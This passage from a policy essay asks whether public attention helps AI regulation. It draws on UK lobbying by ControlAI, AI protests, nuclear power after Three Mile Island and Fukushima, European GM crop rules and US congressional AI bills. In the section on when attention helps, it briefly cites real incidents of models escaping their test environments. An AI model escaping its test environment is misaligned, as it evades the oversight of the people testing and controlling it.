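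Friends of the Earth's climate campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and a climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the launch. ControlAI's supporters have achieved less so far. They have obtained two debates in the Lords and proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has rejected both Sobel's bill and the idea of an AI "kill switch". So far the briefings have affected some lawmakers' public statements much more than ministers' actions.

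Even the signatures may overstate the effect, because lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email. García Martínez also credits two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development. When Burnham issued his warning in November, he cited AISI and the heads of AI companies, not campaigners. This is only weak evidence against ControlAI's influence, since a prime minister has little reason to credit a group whose bill he has turned down.

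ControlAI used public opinion in its meetings, so its campaign is not a pure test of quiet persuasion. García Martínez brought YouGov results and press cuttings, and lawmakers often asked to keep the articles. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list also sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced only five to ten signatures. A campaign aimed at lawmakers can also pick up other causes. Berger told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI capabilities, which is not a safety measure.

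### Do protests and extinction warnings backfire?

AI protests have been small. Transformer estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a march in San Francisco in March 2026. The following month, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted on the public forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

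Leicht fears that the public will blame the whole field for its most extreme members. Research on climate protest is more encouraging. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if people can tell the two apart, but doubts that people could do so in AI safety, where the groups often share funders. Violence may also have a different effect from blocking a road. Still, the share of American voters who thought AI could get out of control was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025, so the attack on Altman's house had no obvious effect on concern.

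Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested more directly whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Governments, however, have limited time and money, and AISI dropped its work on bias when it narrowed its mandate. Chen's concern about institutions may therefore be justified even if warnings do not distract the public.

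### Nuclear power after two accidents

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident dominated the news, and that September nearly 200,000 people protested against nuclear power in New York.

A presidential commission blamed the accident on poor training, confusing control rooms and the regulator's own attitudes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then demanded better training, equipment and emergency plans. Power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. These reforms dealt with what had gone wrong and lasted long after the protests ended. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a rough sign of poor operation, fell sharply over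 the following decade, though growing experience probably helped too.

The harm also lasted. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so it did not start the industry's decline, but the regulator did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. A comment on Roots of Progress, a technology newsletter, praises the engineering that came out of nuclear safety work but criticises an approval system with no incentive to balance costs and benefits. AI regulation could develop a similar problem if a regulator is blamed for every accident but never for delaying a useful product.

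In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within days the government responded by ordering the oldest German reactors to shut down temporarily. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Public opinion had produced this policy, but when the last three reactors shut in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans opposed the closure.

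Closing the reactors removed their accident risk, but German plants did not face tsunamis like the one that hit Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) found that coal power and imported electricity replaced most of the output lost in the first closures. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Public attention had led to a firm and lasting policy that probably did more harm than good.

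The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weakest on enforcement. Inspectors can visit every reactor, and a closed plant stays where it is, but anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model can run it elsewhere. A country that stopped developing AI would still be exposed to foreign models. The American nuclear regulator already had legal power over plants in 1979, whereas AISI has none over developers.

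### Genetically modified crops in Europe

British supermarkets began selling tomato purée labelled as genetically modified (GM) in 1996, and it sold well. The same year, the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe. Shipments of American soya also arrived that year with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Shoppers could no longer choose whether to buy GM soya, and they had less reason to trust official assurances. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the crops, newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food", and by the end of 1999 the main supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

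Governments followed with restrictions. The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, and in 1999 five member states said they would block approvals until the EU had better rules on labelling and tracing, which it adopted in 2003. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation without showing a health or environmental risk, and more than half have opted out for all or part of their territory. Restrictions have therefore lasted for more than two decades, long after GM food stopped being front-page news.

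Europe's rules on GM crops addressed public distrust better than they addressed the actual risks. A European Commission review in 2010, covering 130 research projects, concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. Some environmental risks were real, however. British field trials found fewer weeds and insects among GM beet and oilseed rape than among conventional varieties, because of the weedkillers farmers used on them, but more among GM maize. Regulating the weedkillers would have dealt with that problem more precisely than regulating genetic modification. Europe also continued to import GM soya as animal feed, and meat from those animals needs no GM label.

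Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at little cost because shoppers gained almost nothing from them. Many people and businesses already find AI useful, so a boycott would be harder to sustain. Most scientists thought approved GM foods were safe, whereas many leading AI researchers are among those warning about AI. Public pressure on AI is therefore less likely to pull policy away from expert advice than pressure over GM food was, at least on whether there is a serious risk.

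### When attention seems to help

The Three Mile Island accident led to useful reforms because investigators could identify a fault and a regulator had the power to correct it. Something similar may be happening in Australia, where the Medicare breach exposed slow reporting and ministers could return to shelved proposals. The GM campaign had no accident to investigate, so politicians responded mainly to distrust. Warnings about superintelligence have the same weakness because no such system exists to investigate. Attention to actual failures, such as models escaping their test environments, gives lawmakers more specific problems to fix.

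In the United States, public attention has started to produce proposals of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three plans before Congress a month after the midterms. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for testing advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". AI had featured in the election campaign mostly through arguments about data centres, but politicians turned to frontier AI afterwards. The summer's incidents probably also contributed. None of the plans has become law.

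Attention also has to be strong enough in both parties to get a bill through Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats 56 Senate seats, two more than the early projection, so an AI bill needs at least four Republicans to get past a filibuster and at least 11 to override a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks getting past a filibuster is probably possible. He expects that, at today's level of concern, overriding a veto would be hard or would require weakening the rules until they were of little use. He sees better prospects for narrower measures such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting.

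Delay could waste the opportunity even if most members want to act. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. If Downs is right and members spend 2027 arguing over who should write the law, voters may lose interest before members have a bill to vote on.
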